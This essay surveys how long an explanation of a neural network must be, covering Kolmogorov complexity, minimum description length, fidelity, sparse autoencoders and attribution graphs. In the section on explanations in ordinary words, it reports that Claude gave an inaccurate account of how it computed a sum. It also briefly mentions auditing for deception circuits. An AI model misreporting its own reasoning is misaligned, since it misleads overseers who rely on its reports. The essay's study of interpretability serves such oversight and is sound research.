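# How much explanation is needed to justify the behaviour of learned AI systems

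## What it means to justify a learned system, and how length is counted

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The most common kind is the neural network. It turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as a label, a probability or the next word of a sentence. The output also depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out more or less random. A training program runs the network on examples (the training data), measures how far each output is from the right one, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the outputs are often very good, even on new inputs, although nobody chose the value of any single parameter.

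People who depend on such a network usually want a reason to believe its outputs. People disagree about how long an explanation would have to be to provide that reason, and whether a person could ever get through it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they are measuring different things.

Lack of access is not the obstacle. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They had all the weights and could compute any internal quantity they liked. Even so, neither they nor anyone they knew could say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare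 the position to that of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will, and who would still have to work out what the whole system does. (Mechanistic interpretability is research into the causal mechanisms inside trained networks.)

Reading all of a network's weights would not give a person more reason to trust its next answer either, and it would take years. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) calculates how long. An adult reads English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, which comes to roughly 4 billion bits in a year of reading day and night. A network with one billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, takes up 16 billion bits in the usual format, so reading it would take about four years.

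### Describing, justifying and giving reasons

The word "explanation" can mean several things of very different sizes. For a network that decides loan applications for a bank, one is a description of the whole system, a text from which someone could work out the decision on any possible application. The network's weights, together with the code that runs them, are such a text.

The bank's regulator may want something narrower, a justification of one behaviour claim. A behaviour claim is a specific statement about the system, such as "fewer than 5% of the loans it approves go unpaid". The explanation then only has to support that statement. An applicant who has been refused a loan wants something narrower still, the reasons for one decision, such as that her income was too low for the sum and she had missed two payments. Those reasons may be accurate about her without giving the regulator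 any information about the next applicant.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) formalises part of this. A global explanation has to match the system on all inputs, while a local one has to match it only near a single input. A global explanation also works locally, so at the same accuracy a local one never has to be longer, and it may be much shorter. Many arguments about explanation go wrong because they confuse these tasks. Even if someone proves that nobody could read a full description of the system, the 5% claim may still have a short justification. That justification would need more than a tidy reason for one refusal.

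The regulator could also skip explanation and check how many of the last ten thousand loans went unpaid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken this to believing an oracle because it has been right before, as opposed to believing an answer because of the content of an explanation of how the model reached it. Checking the track record takes little effort and is often good enough. But it supports the claim only for applicants and times like those in the record, and the cases that worry people most tend to be different.

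### Three measures of size

The size of an explanation can be measured in three ways. Its description length is the number of bits or words needed to write it down. Its checking effort is the number of steps, or the time, needed to confirm that it supports its claim. Its reading time is how long a person needs to read and understand it. These measures often do not rise and fall together.

A game of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) can run from the first mark to the last in exactly 255,168 ways. Yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play, as Lillicrap and Kording point out, whereas nobody knows a comparably short policy for the board game Go. Under one such set of rules, a player completes a line if possible, otherwise blocks a line the opponent is about to complete, and otherwise takes the centre, a corner if the centre is taken, or any free square if the corners are taken too.

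A player who follows the list never loses when moving first, but can lose when moving second. A player who moves first takes the centre, and by symmetry the opponent has only two different replies, a corner or an edge. A person can follow both to the end on paper and find no loss. When the player moves second, the opponent can take a corner, the player takes the centre, and the opponent takes the opposite corner. The player, with nothing to complete or block, takes a third corner. The opponent must then block by taking the last corner, which creates two threats at once. The three rules therefore justify the behaviour claim "never loses when moving first". The wider claim "never loses" is false for these rules, and would need a longer list that deals with such double threats.

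Other explanations of unbeatable play have quite different sizes. Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, starts from a seven-line search routine that tries every move and every reply to the end of each game. A few more lines to score the endings make it a perfect player. It visits 549,946 positions, because it revisits the same board each time a different order of moves leads to it. A person inspecting one position a second would need more than six days nonstop. Three extra lines make the routine skip boards it has already visited, which reduces the count to 16,168. Treating rotated and mirrored boards as one reduces it to 2,271, so a slightly longer program cuts the number of positions by a factor of more than two hundred.

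Lomont then compressed the result into a look-up table of 96 positions with a move for each, 22 for a player who moves first and 74 for one who moves second. The table's text is longer than the search routine's, but using it takes only one lookup per move, after turning the board to match the entry. The table is also easy to check. For each entry, the check makes the stored move, tries every reply, and confirms that the game has ended without a loss or that the new position is also in the table. No entry leaves the opponent more than eight replies, so the whole check takes fewer than 800 steps.

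The table covers both seats and is quick to use and check, but hardly anyone could remember it or explain the idea behind it. The three rules take seconds to read but cover half as much. We can call one of these explanations "shorter" only after specifying how we measure length and which claim we want to justify.

### The shortest possible description

Description length has a well-developed theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x:

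K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. Suzuki and Wang give the example of the string "01" repeated a million times, which fills hundreds of pages but has very low complexity because one line of code can print it. The results of two million coin tosses, by contrast, almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The choice of programming language matters little, since switching languages changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on x. A more serious problem is that no general method can compute K(x). Producing a short description proves that one exists, but it is in general impossible to prove that no shorter one does, so claims about the minimum length of an explanation usually rest on indirect argument.

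K(x) also ignores running time. By this measure, Lomont's bare search routine is an excellent explanation, even though it searches half a million positions. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their results, which use Kolmogorov complexity, ignore running time, and they treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for human understanding.

K(x) also doesn't depend on who is reading, but a variant called conditional complexity can. Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it already has y. If y is what the reader knows, K(x|y) measures how much the reader still has to be told. The three rules above are short only for someone who knows what a line and a corner are. Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, take this further and score an explanation by how much the recipient's understanding changes. Their score for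 understanding multiplies several quantities, including how compactly the recipient stores the information, how well it connects with other things the recipient knows, and how well the recipient can use it in tests, so the score is zero if any of them is zero. Nobody could calculate it exactly, since it contains Kolmogorov complexities. Under this measure, a short text can still explain nothing to the person who receives it.

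A more practical relative of Kolmogorov complexity is the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It applies to a set of data and a choice of explanations for them, and it picks the explanation with the smallest total

L(explanation) + L(data given explanation)

where L is a length in bits under some agreed code. The second term is the cost of whatever the explanation fails to predict. Suppose a network has answered yes or no to 1,000 inputs. Writing the answers out takes 1,000 bits. A rule that takes 50 bits to state predicts 990 of them correctly, and it takes about 88 bits more to say how many exceptions there are and where they fall, for a total of 138. A rule of 200 bits that predicts every answer comes to about 210 by the same accounting. The principle prefers the 50-bit rule, errors included.

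This kind of compression is close to what many philosophers mean by understanding, but understanding must involve more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file compresses a document without helping anyone understand it. On their account, an explanation is a compression that conveys understanding, and that understanding has to generalise to cases outside the original data. The equation of an idealised pendulum, with its starting position and speed, reproduces every observation so far and predicts the next one. Lomont's table is useless on a four-by-four board, whereas the rule "complete a line, otherwise block" still makes sense there, although someone would have to check again whether it is enough.

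For neural networks, the account assumes that humans could grasp every concept that matters to a network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this large assumption openly and call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They describe it as a conjecture that interpretability research needs, but offer no argument that it is true.

### Fidelity

The 50-bit rule gets about ten answers in a thousand wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on the fidelity required, meaning how closely an explanation must match what the system does. Rao treats the system as a function f and the explanation as a simpler function g that imitates it, and measures the mismatch in two ways. The expected error is the average disagreement over the inputs that occur in practice. The worst-case error is the largest disagreement on any input. For a permitted error δ, Rao defines κ(δ) as the complexity of the simplest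 explanation whose error is at most δ.

The length of the explanation therefore depends on the permitted error δ, and a single figure for it means little. As δ grows, κ(δ) can only fall or stay level. With no error permitted on any input, κ(0) equals K(f), the complexity of the system itself. This is true almost by definition, because a function that agrees with f everywhere is f. It does not determine how fast κ(δ) falls once some error is permitted, which is what matters in practice.

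Whether an explanation counts as accurate can depend on whether we measure its average or worst-case error. For example, if a network reads medical scans and flags one in a hundred as cancer, the explanation "it calls every scan healthy" is a few words long and matches the network 99% of the time. It does well on average, but it is wrong about every scan the network flags, and those are the ones people most need explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that one must also specify the metric. Someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a finer scale than someone who wants to steer a chatbot's tone.

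An explanation may need to match more than a network's outputs. A look-up table and a search program can choose the same move in every position but work in completely different ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter and requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's intermediate values, layer by layer. The difference hardly matters in noughts and crosses, where one can test every position. It matters a good deal for a language model, because nobody can list all its possible inputs, and a match in mechanism is some reason to expect the explanation to hold on untested inputs.

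### Where the views divide

There are five competing views on how much explanation is enough. The most demanding is that a full explanation is as long as everything the system has learned. A second is that a short explanation is enough if it covers the behaviour in question. A third is that explanations should be mathematical arguments for machines to check, and a fourth is that a person needs to check only a small part of a long explanation. The fifth is that human capacity sets the limit. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, used the term "human window" for the range of programs that a person can both understand and carry out. Much of the disagreement depends on four questions that experiments can inform. Does understanding a network shorten the proof of what it does? Does the explanation have to grow as the system becomes more capable than the people or models that judge it? Can rules,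 or a few decisive features of the input, replace the full explanation? Do longer explanations and summaries inform people, or only persuade them?

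## The view that a full explanation is as long as what the system has learned

A network that recognises thousands of kinds of object must contain many facts about those objects, so a text that leaves out most of those facts cannot account for everything the network does. Lillicrap and Kording argued this in 2019 to persuade neuroscientists that studying how a brain learns is easier than describing what it has learned.

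### Where the length comes from

They begin with the contrast between a network's short training code and its millions of weights. Students who learn the code can change it and build working networks of their own, but nobody can do anything similar with the weights. The extra information must come mainly from the training data, because the weights are just what the code computes from the data and some random starting numbers. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity,

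K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(random numbers) + a constant

A network therefore has a short description for anyone who already has the data: "run this code on these files". But nobody can memorise that much data. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, calculated that one person working eight hours a day would need over 40 years just to check the labels on the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, at 30 seconds a picture. A thousand people reading full-time would need nearly four years to read the text used to train the language model GPT-3.

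The inequality sets only an upper limit. A network trained on a billion sums might learn nothing more than a method for adding. Lillicrap and Kording therefore also need the claim that the world itself is irregular. In their example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so a description has to list each one. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object, and Lillicrap and Kording suggest that people may know megabytes about each. The total depends heavily on that guess. It is 30 gigabytes at one megabyte per category, but only 3 megabytes, or two or three long novels, at a hundred bytes per category.

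Some domains are simple. Lillicrap and Kording expect a good model to capture the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns, for example. Go is at the other extreme. They call its rules heavy-tailed, meaning that after a player has learned any small number of them, learning the rest would still improve play a great deal. People have long tried to capture the game in instruction books, largely without success.

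A made-up example shows why the tail matters. If each new rule halves the share of positions in which a player goes wrong, ten rules reduce the error rate from 100% to about 0.1%. If the error rate instead falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rules, 100 rules leave it at 10%, reaching 1% takes 10,000 rules, and reaching 0.1% takes a million. In a domain like the second, the shortest explanation grows very quickly as the permitted error shrinks.

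Lillicrap and Kording also argue from the number of possible Go games, which they put at about 10^1600 even when counting only reasonably probable ones. Learning something that rules out half of them leaves almost as many as before. This part of the argument is weak, because a single rule that halved the options at every move would cut the count by a factor of more than 10^240 over the 800 moves they assume. In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from heaps, one line of arithmetic gives perfect play however large the heaps are. So a game can have a very short strategy even if it can be played in a huge number of ways. The long failure to find a short strategy for Go is better evidence than the number of games.

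AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, combines a search that is easy to explain with a neural network that is not. The search tries out lines of play, which a person can follow move by move. The network scores positions, and each score depends on what the network learned from a huge number of games. A programmer could make AlphaGo display a few lines of play that agree with a score, and these might well convince a viewer, but they would explain little about where the score came from. Making the program rely mostly on search would make it easier to follow but worse at Go. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants the reasons behind each score. Someone who only wants to know how far to rely on the scores can ask what games the network trained on and how often its judgements turned out right.

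### What compression has achieved

If most of what a network has learned is incompressible, attempts to shrink the network should run into a limit. Engineers can remove connections that matter little, or train a small network to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. Lillicrap and Kording reported that, as of 2019, such methods could not readily bring a network trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 free parameters, though they noted one possible exception.

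That figure reflects what engineers could do at the time and doesn't prove that nothing smaller exists. It is also surprisingly low. In the usual 16-bit format, 100,000 parameters take up 1.6 million bits, which a person could read in three and a half hours at the speed Suzuki and Wang use. The reader still wouldn't understand the network, and Lillicrap and Kording stress that these compressed networks are not understandable in any meaningful sense. A network this small is hard to understand because the individual numbers mean nothing to the reader, not because there are too many to read.

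Gao, Rajaram and colleagues later addressed that problem directly by training language models with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for one simple task. The remaining neurons often matched natural concepts, and the connections between them were few enough for a person to follow. So compressed networks are not always unreadable, at least for small parts of small models. But the models lost capability as the weights became sparser. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, although it remained difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

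Another approach leaves the network unchanged and translates its internal values into a more readable form. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those values as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one concept. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, asked how much of the original network this translation preserves. The best result he knew of was OpenAI's 2024 autoencoder for GPT-4, which had 16 million dictionary entries. When the translated values replaced the originals, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

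Researchers often report much better figures for similar results because they use a more forgiving scale. Language models are scored by their loss, which is lower when they predict the next word better. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the translated values and to 13 if someone erases the internal values. The translation has then "recovered" 10 of the 11 points that erasing the values added, or 91%. Yet a rise from 2 to 3 can undo most of what training achieved, so the same autoencoder can look like a poor explanation on the stricter scale.

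Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding standard for a description, which is that a programmer could use it to write a program that recognises objects or plays a game, without training anything. They accept that a rougher account might help to predict something like eye movements. Their argument makes it very unlikely that a short text could meet the demanding standard in a complicated domain, but it does not rule out a short justification of a single claim about behaviour.

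### A manual for a ten-terabyte model

The weights of the largest models take up terabytes. If a full explanation had to be as long as the file of weights, the explanation of a ten-terabyte model would fill about ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. A person reading 250 words a minute without pause would need roughly 16,000 years to finish them.

The manual could be shorter because its readers already know a lot. The weights have to encode what a balloon is, whereas the manual can just use the word. If human concepts made the manual a hundred times shorter, which is only a guess, 100,000 books would remain, and reading them would take one person 160 years. A thousand people working eight hours a day could finish in about six months, which a large company could afford. However, each of them would have read only a hundred of the books, and all of them could miss a behaviour that depended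 on facts scattered across books read by different people.

A full explanation may not have to be nearly as long as what the system has learned, but Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, give one reason to expect a long one. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, the model itself could probably be made orders of magnitude more efficient. Developers spend enormous sums on running large models and would gladly make them more efficient, so their continued need for large models is evidence against very short explanations.

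But developers want programs that run quickly, and a short description can be very slow to run, like Lomont's seven-line search routine for noughts and crosses. The weights also seem to contain much more than the network needs. Sarkar mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match it if trained alone. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often keep most of their behaviour when someone removes entire layers. The file size is therefore little more than an upper limit on the length of the shortest full description, and nobody knows how much shorter that description is.

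A long manual is also less of a problem for some purposes. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows for explanations as large as the network, because they are meant for an algorithm rather than a person. If a particular worry, such as deception, involves only a tiny part of the network, a person investigating it can skip most of the manual. The figure of 16,000 years applies to someone who wants an account of everything the model does, at close to full fidelity.

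### The record of every run

Bushnaq thinks it is too early to worry about this trade-off between length and fidelity. He compares himself to a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla. The scholar does not need a description of every plate and cable, but does need to know how a combustion engine works. Bushnaq wants a sketch of a program that could talk and that he could write himself.

Jason Gross, who works on interpretability and software verification, objected that the starting point should be the length of a full record of running the network on all its training data, not the size of the network. The weights determine what the network will do, but listing them does not show that any particular claim about its behaviour is true. To prove such a claim by brute force, someone with no insight into the network would have to run it on every input and write down each step of arithmetic.

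This record is far longer than the list of weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and its training text came to nearly 500 billion tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. Each token passes through essentially all the weights, so the record of a single pass through the text would contain nearly 10^23 multiplications, making it hundreds of billions of times longer than the list.

In *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Gross what is wrong with just running a network on all the examples. Gross described a tiny network that reads a few numbers and picks out the largest. With four numbers, trying every possible input takes a minute or so. Each extra number multiplies the work by how many values it can take. Gross compared the compute needed for twenty numbers to that used to train GPT-4, but by his own rule it would be far more. Even with ten possible values per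 number, going from four numbers to twenty would turn one minute into about 19 billion years.

One can also stop checking inputs early and prove a weaker claim. Without running the network, one can prove only that its accuracy is at least 0%. If it gets half of all the inputs right, checking those proves an accuracy of at least 50%, and each further correct answer raises the guaranteed figure a little. Proving 95% accuracy this way therefore requires running the network on at least 95% of the inputs. Gross treats this as the amount of computation a proof needs when it contains no understanding, and he proposes to measure understanding by how much it reduces that amount. Random sampling takes far less computation than either kind of proof, but it can miss rare inputs on which the network fails badly.

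Gross's objection implies that the ten million books should be compared with the record of every run of the model rather than with its weights. A manual of that length is no shorter than the weights, but if it did establish how the model behaves, it would be an enormous compression of the record. A human reader still could not finish the manual or the record.

Gross and Bushnaq also want different things from an explanation. Gross thinks that if the scholar understood how a spark forms and how petrol burns, a frame-by-frame account of the car would eventually convince him that it can move, even if he could not hold the whole account in his head at once. That would justify the claim "this car can move", but it would not enable him to design an engine, which is closer to what Bushnaq wants.

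### When the explanation cannot grow with the model

Sarkar starts from the finding that too much information overwhelms users and defeats the purpose of an explanation. The amount people can take in does not grow with the size of the model, so explanations of larger models have to leave out more. A one-kilobyte paragraph about a two-gigabyte model compresses it two million to one, and for a ten-terabyte model the ratio is ten billion to one. Diagrams can convey more than text in some domains, but this helps only to a limited extent.

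Although the ratio rises, explanations don't necessarily get worse, because most of the weights in a larger model may have nothing to do with the decision that someone is asking about. Sarkar's examples show how much an explanation can safely omit. An employee who arrives late can say that the bus was cancelled, and nobody needs a full account of the employee's mind. Sarkar adds that in many low-stakes uses, people rarely want an explanation at all. Sarkar therefore thinks that explanations may never match the complexity of models, but that this matters less than it seems to. Missing detail is a problem mainly when the use is risky and the detail could change the decision.

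Engineers can model flowing water with equations that ignore its individual molecules, and Sarkar uses this example to show that knowing every parameter of an AI system may be unnecessary. But there is no general formula for the paths of three bodies under gravity, even though the laws are simple, so one usually has to compute the motion step by step. *The limited upside of interpretability* applies this point to AI systems that act in the world, arguing that the most efficient way to predict such a system is generally to run it in its actual environment. Less detailed models might still make some reliable predictions.

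Lillicrap and Kording explain why the comparison with physics may fail. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and keep almost no trace of their past. But each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that in effect goes back to birth. The weights of a trained network seem closer to the brain, since they store particular facts, and averaging over facts about balloons and bicycles would destroy them. Averages may still work for properties that depend little on particular facts, such as whether a model is trying to be honest. Only experiments can settle whether such properties have simple signatures inside a network.

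Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to specific neurons and circuits. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules. They also list disappointing results. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. These are real failures, but only of particular methods up to May 2025. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes mechanistic interpretability as starting to feel exciting again.

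Their argument about length sets an extreme target. They doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph, which would ideally fit in a person's short-term memory. They are very likely right about a model's behaviour as a whole. But a terabyte is a billion times larger than a kilobyte, and people routinely rely on explanations of intermediate length, such as textbooks and aircraft manuals.

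Hendrycks and Hiscott's strongest argument is that much of a large model's complexity is there to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and that those situations are often the dangerous ones. An explanation that keeps the main patterns and drops the exceptions could therefore be accurate on nearly all inputs but useless for safety. This assumes that a safety claim needs an explanation that is accurate on rare inputs, which is reasonable when a single failure could be catastrophic. But the same objection applies to the approach they prefer, because a pattern of activity that usually indicates honesty is also a compressed description of the model and could also fail in the rare cases that matter most.

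## The view that a short explanation is enough for the behaviour in question

Most people who want an explanation of a model are interested in one kind of behaviour. A hospital may need to know when a chatbot invents drug interactions, but it does not need an explanation of what the chatbot knows about unrelated subjects. On this view, how long an explanation needs to be depends on the claim being made about the behaviour, and the size of the network matters only as far as it affects that claim.

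### The engine and the blueprint

One argument for this view comes from Bushnaq's analogy with a car, in which Bushnaq wants to understand the combustion engine before the rest. A few pages on how engines work would also help a newcomer guess what many of the car's other parts are for. Bushnaq was responding to a common hope among interpretability researchers for "enumerative safety", which means describing every part of a network and confirming that each looks safe.

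The argument assumes that there is an engine to find. One person who replied to Bushnaq doubted this, and guessed that any short sketch would be disappointing and that an illuminating account might be tremendously complex. Others proposed a test on the TinyStories models, small networks that write simple children's stories. One has a single layer and 21 million parameters, and writes passable sentences with incoherent plots. A commenter guessed that translating a model of this kind into ordinary code would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled rules. The single-layer model's weights take up about 42 megabytes in the usual format, so if the guess is right, the translation might be no shorter than the network.

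Even a good account of how learned systems work in general would not justify much about a particular model's behaviour. For that, the view needs short explanations of specific behaviours.

Sharkey's *Sparsify* (2024) is a research agenda for breaking networks into readable parts. In the discussion under it, a defender of the agenda replied to the ten-terabyte estimate by suggesting that an audit for deception might only need to identify the deception circuits and detect when they are active. By the defender's rough estimate, that might mean explaining 0.0001% of the network, though interpretability methods that keep working when further training changes the model might need nearly all of it. In the ten-terabyte manual, 0.0001% is about ten books the length of *Moby-Dick*, which one person could read in about 140 hours. The percentage was an illustration and was not based on any measurement,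 and the reading time does not include the work of finding those ten books among ten million.

### Splitting a network into readable parts

A small part of a network can be explained only if it means something, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over several neurons.

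Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this. In the notation of *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), they turn a network's internal values x into a list z, which can be longer than x but has few nonzero entries, and then rebuild an approximation x̂ from z. A common version trains the autoencoder to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is called a feature, and people label it by looking at the texts that activate it.

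The number of active features is a poor measure of description length. Suppose a layer has ten internal values with 256 possible levels each, which take 80 bits to write down. A dictionary with one feature for every possible combination of values would need only one active feature at a time, but specifying which one would also take 80 bits.

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) therefore scores sparse autoencoders by description length, applying the minimum description length principle to a network's internal values. The two scores usually favour similar autoencoders. Where they differed in experiments on a standard set of handwritten digits, minimising description length gave more intuitive results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *Evaluating Explanations* that the change also prevented the unwanted splitting of one feature into several narrower ones, and gave researchers a principled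 way to choose the dictionary size.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) extends this accounting to features grouped in blocks. The b features in a block switch on together, which suits visual concepts that vary in more than one direction. Identifying which k of G blocks are active takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from G. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with the same number of features, and the same number active, needs log₂ C(Gb, kb) bits. With 1,000 blocks of four features and ten blocks active, the block version needs about 78 bits and the ordinary one about 319. The total description was shortest with blocks of two to four features.

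These savings apply to the code for one internal state. A person also has to know what the dictionary entries mean, and OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million of them. Reading all the labels at one a minute, without stopping, would take about 30 years. A short code therefore helps a reader only if the question involves few entries.

Parameter decomposition applies the same idea to a network's weights. Sharkey, who developed one such method with Bushnaq and three others, discussed it in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). The method splits the weights into components and trains them so that they add up to the original weights, any one input needs only a few of them, and each is as simple as possible. The goal, as stated in the paper's title, is to minimise "mechanistic description length". The components are meant to describe the calculations a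 network carries out, whereas features describe what it represents. To understand one answer, someone could read only the components behind it. The original experiments used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

It may be unnecessary to separate neurons into simpler features before interpreting a network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons seemed to make sense. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. The essay extends the claim to most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. This is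 a minority position. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a survey of the field, holds that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components, and the dispute is why The Information titled its article *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study the original neurons and avoid the loss of fidelity that comes with an autoencoder, though they would still have a great many neurons to interpret.

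### Tracing a single answer

Explaining a model's answer requires knowing how its active features affect one another, as well as which features are active. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. They built a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the model's neurons. For each prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are features and whose lines show how strongly one feature influences another. The replacement doesn't match the original model perfectly, so they added error nodes to account for the difference. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but they show how much the explanation is missing.

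Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines. Removing the weaker nodes typically makes the graph about ten times smaller and reduces the amount of behaviour it explains by about 20%. In one example, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55 and 0.58 for one with 27. The researchers then grouped related nodes by hand and drew a simpler diagram, which lost further detail.

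One such diagram shows how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by suppressing the Dallas features, which weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps, so the two-step account is accurate but incomplete.

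Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a short explanation of why Claude sometimes invents facts. By default, one circuit makes the model decline to answer. Features for familiar names suppress that circuit, and if they activate for a name about which the model has learned nothing else, it makes up an answer. When the researchers switched these features on artificially, Claude answered, quite consistently, that an unknown person called Michael Batkin plays chess. The explanation applies to a whole class of questions and predicts where errors will occur, but not how often, so it could not by itself justify a claim such as "it invents answers to fewer than 1% of questions about people".

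Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those examples, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic, a person took a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, while *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites about two hours for an experienced person. At two hours per graph, each satisfying account takes roughly eight hours if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. Explaining the answers of models that first reason through thousands of words would take far longer.

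Some of this work is getting easier. Attribution graphs copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, but do not explain them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, presents a method called ACC++ that identifies the signals behind those patterns. The method needs only one run of the model and no replacement model.

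### Descriptions in ordinary words

Another way to shorten an explanation is to have a model write it. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal states into readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. These compress each state into a passage of prose instead of a list of features. The prose uses concepts people already know, so they can read it without learning a dictionary of 16 million entries.

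A text can preserve a lot of information about an internal state and still mislead human readers if the models that write and decode it use words differently from people. Models are also unreliable when asked how they work. Attribution graphs showed that Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one. Translating internal states directly into text is meant to avoid this problem, but researchers still need to check the translations against the network, as in the experiment that replaced Texas with California.

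The Jacobian lens produces an even shorter output, a few words for the concepts that a model represents at an intermediate layer. It averages, over many positions in text, how small changes at that layer affect what comes later. Some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts internal states into clusters, largely discards the clusters that give poor readouts, and filters out spurious words. In their preliminary tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Such a readout might include "Texas" but would not show what the model does with it.

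### Choosing between short explanations

Several short explanations can fit the same behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, opens with a case in which two groups of researchers proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model. Its Explanatory Virtues Framework lists properties that, according to several schools in the philosophy of science, make an explanation more likely to be true.

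One of these properties is simplicity, which the framework separates into three versions. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation refers to, conciseness is its length in bits, and the third is Kolmogorov complexity. An autoencoder with few active features is parsimonious, but the 80-bit example shows that it need not be concise.

Another property, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation E has it if no small edit would increase

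log P(data | E) − k(E)

where P(data | E) is the probability that E gives to the observations and k(E) is its complexity. This is the trade-off of minimum description length with the sign reversed. Sparse autoencoders can do badly here, because some of their features barely affect the network's output. A researcher could change those features freely without making any prediction about behaviour worse.

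Ayonrinde and Jaburi also find that circuit-based explanations are weak on unification, since researchers usually study one task at a time and pay little attention to components that several tasks share. If a thousand behaviours each need a separate ten-page explanation, the result is another enormous manual. Induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern, take part in many tasks, so one description of them could serve in many explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing every feature to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved. In their terms, Bushnaq's request for the engine is a request for unification.

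### Finding the part that matters

Someone may have to understand much of the rest of a network to pick out the right 0.0001% of it. One reply to Bushnaq makes a similar point about his engine: researchers who work upwards from components may be unable to explain how GPT-4 talks until they can accurately explain arbitrary parts of it.

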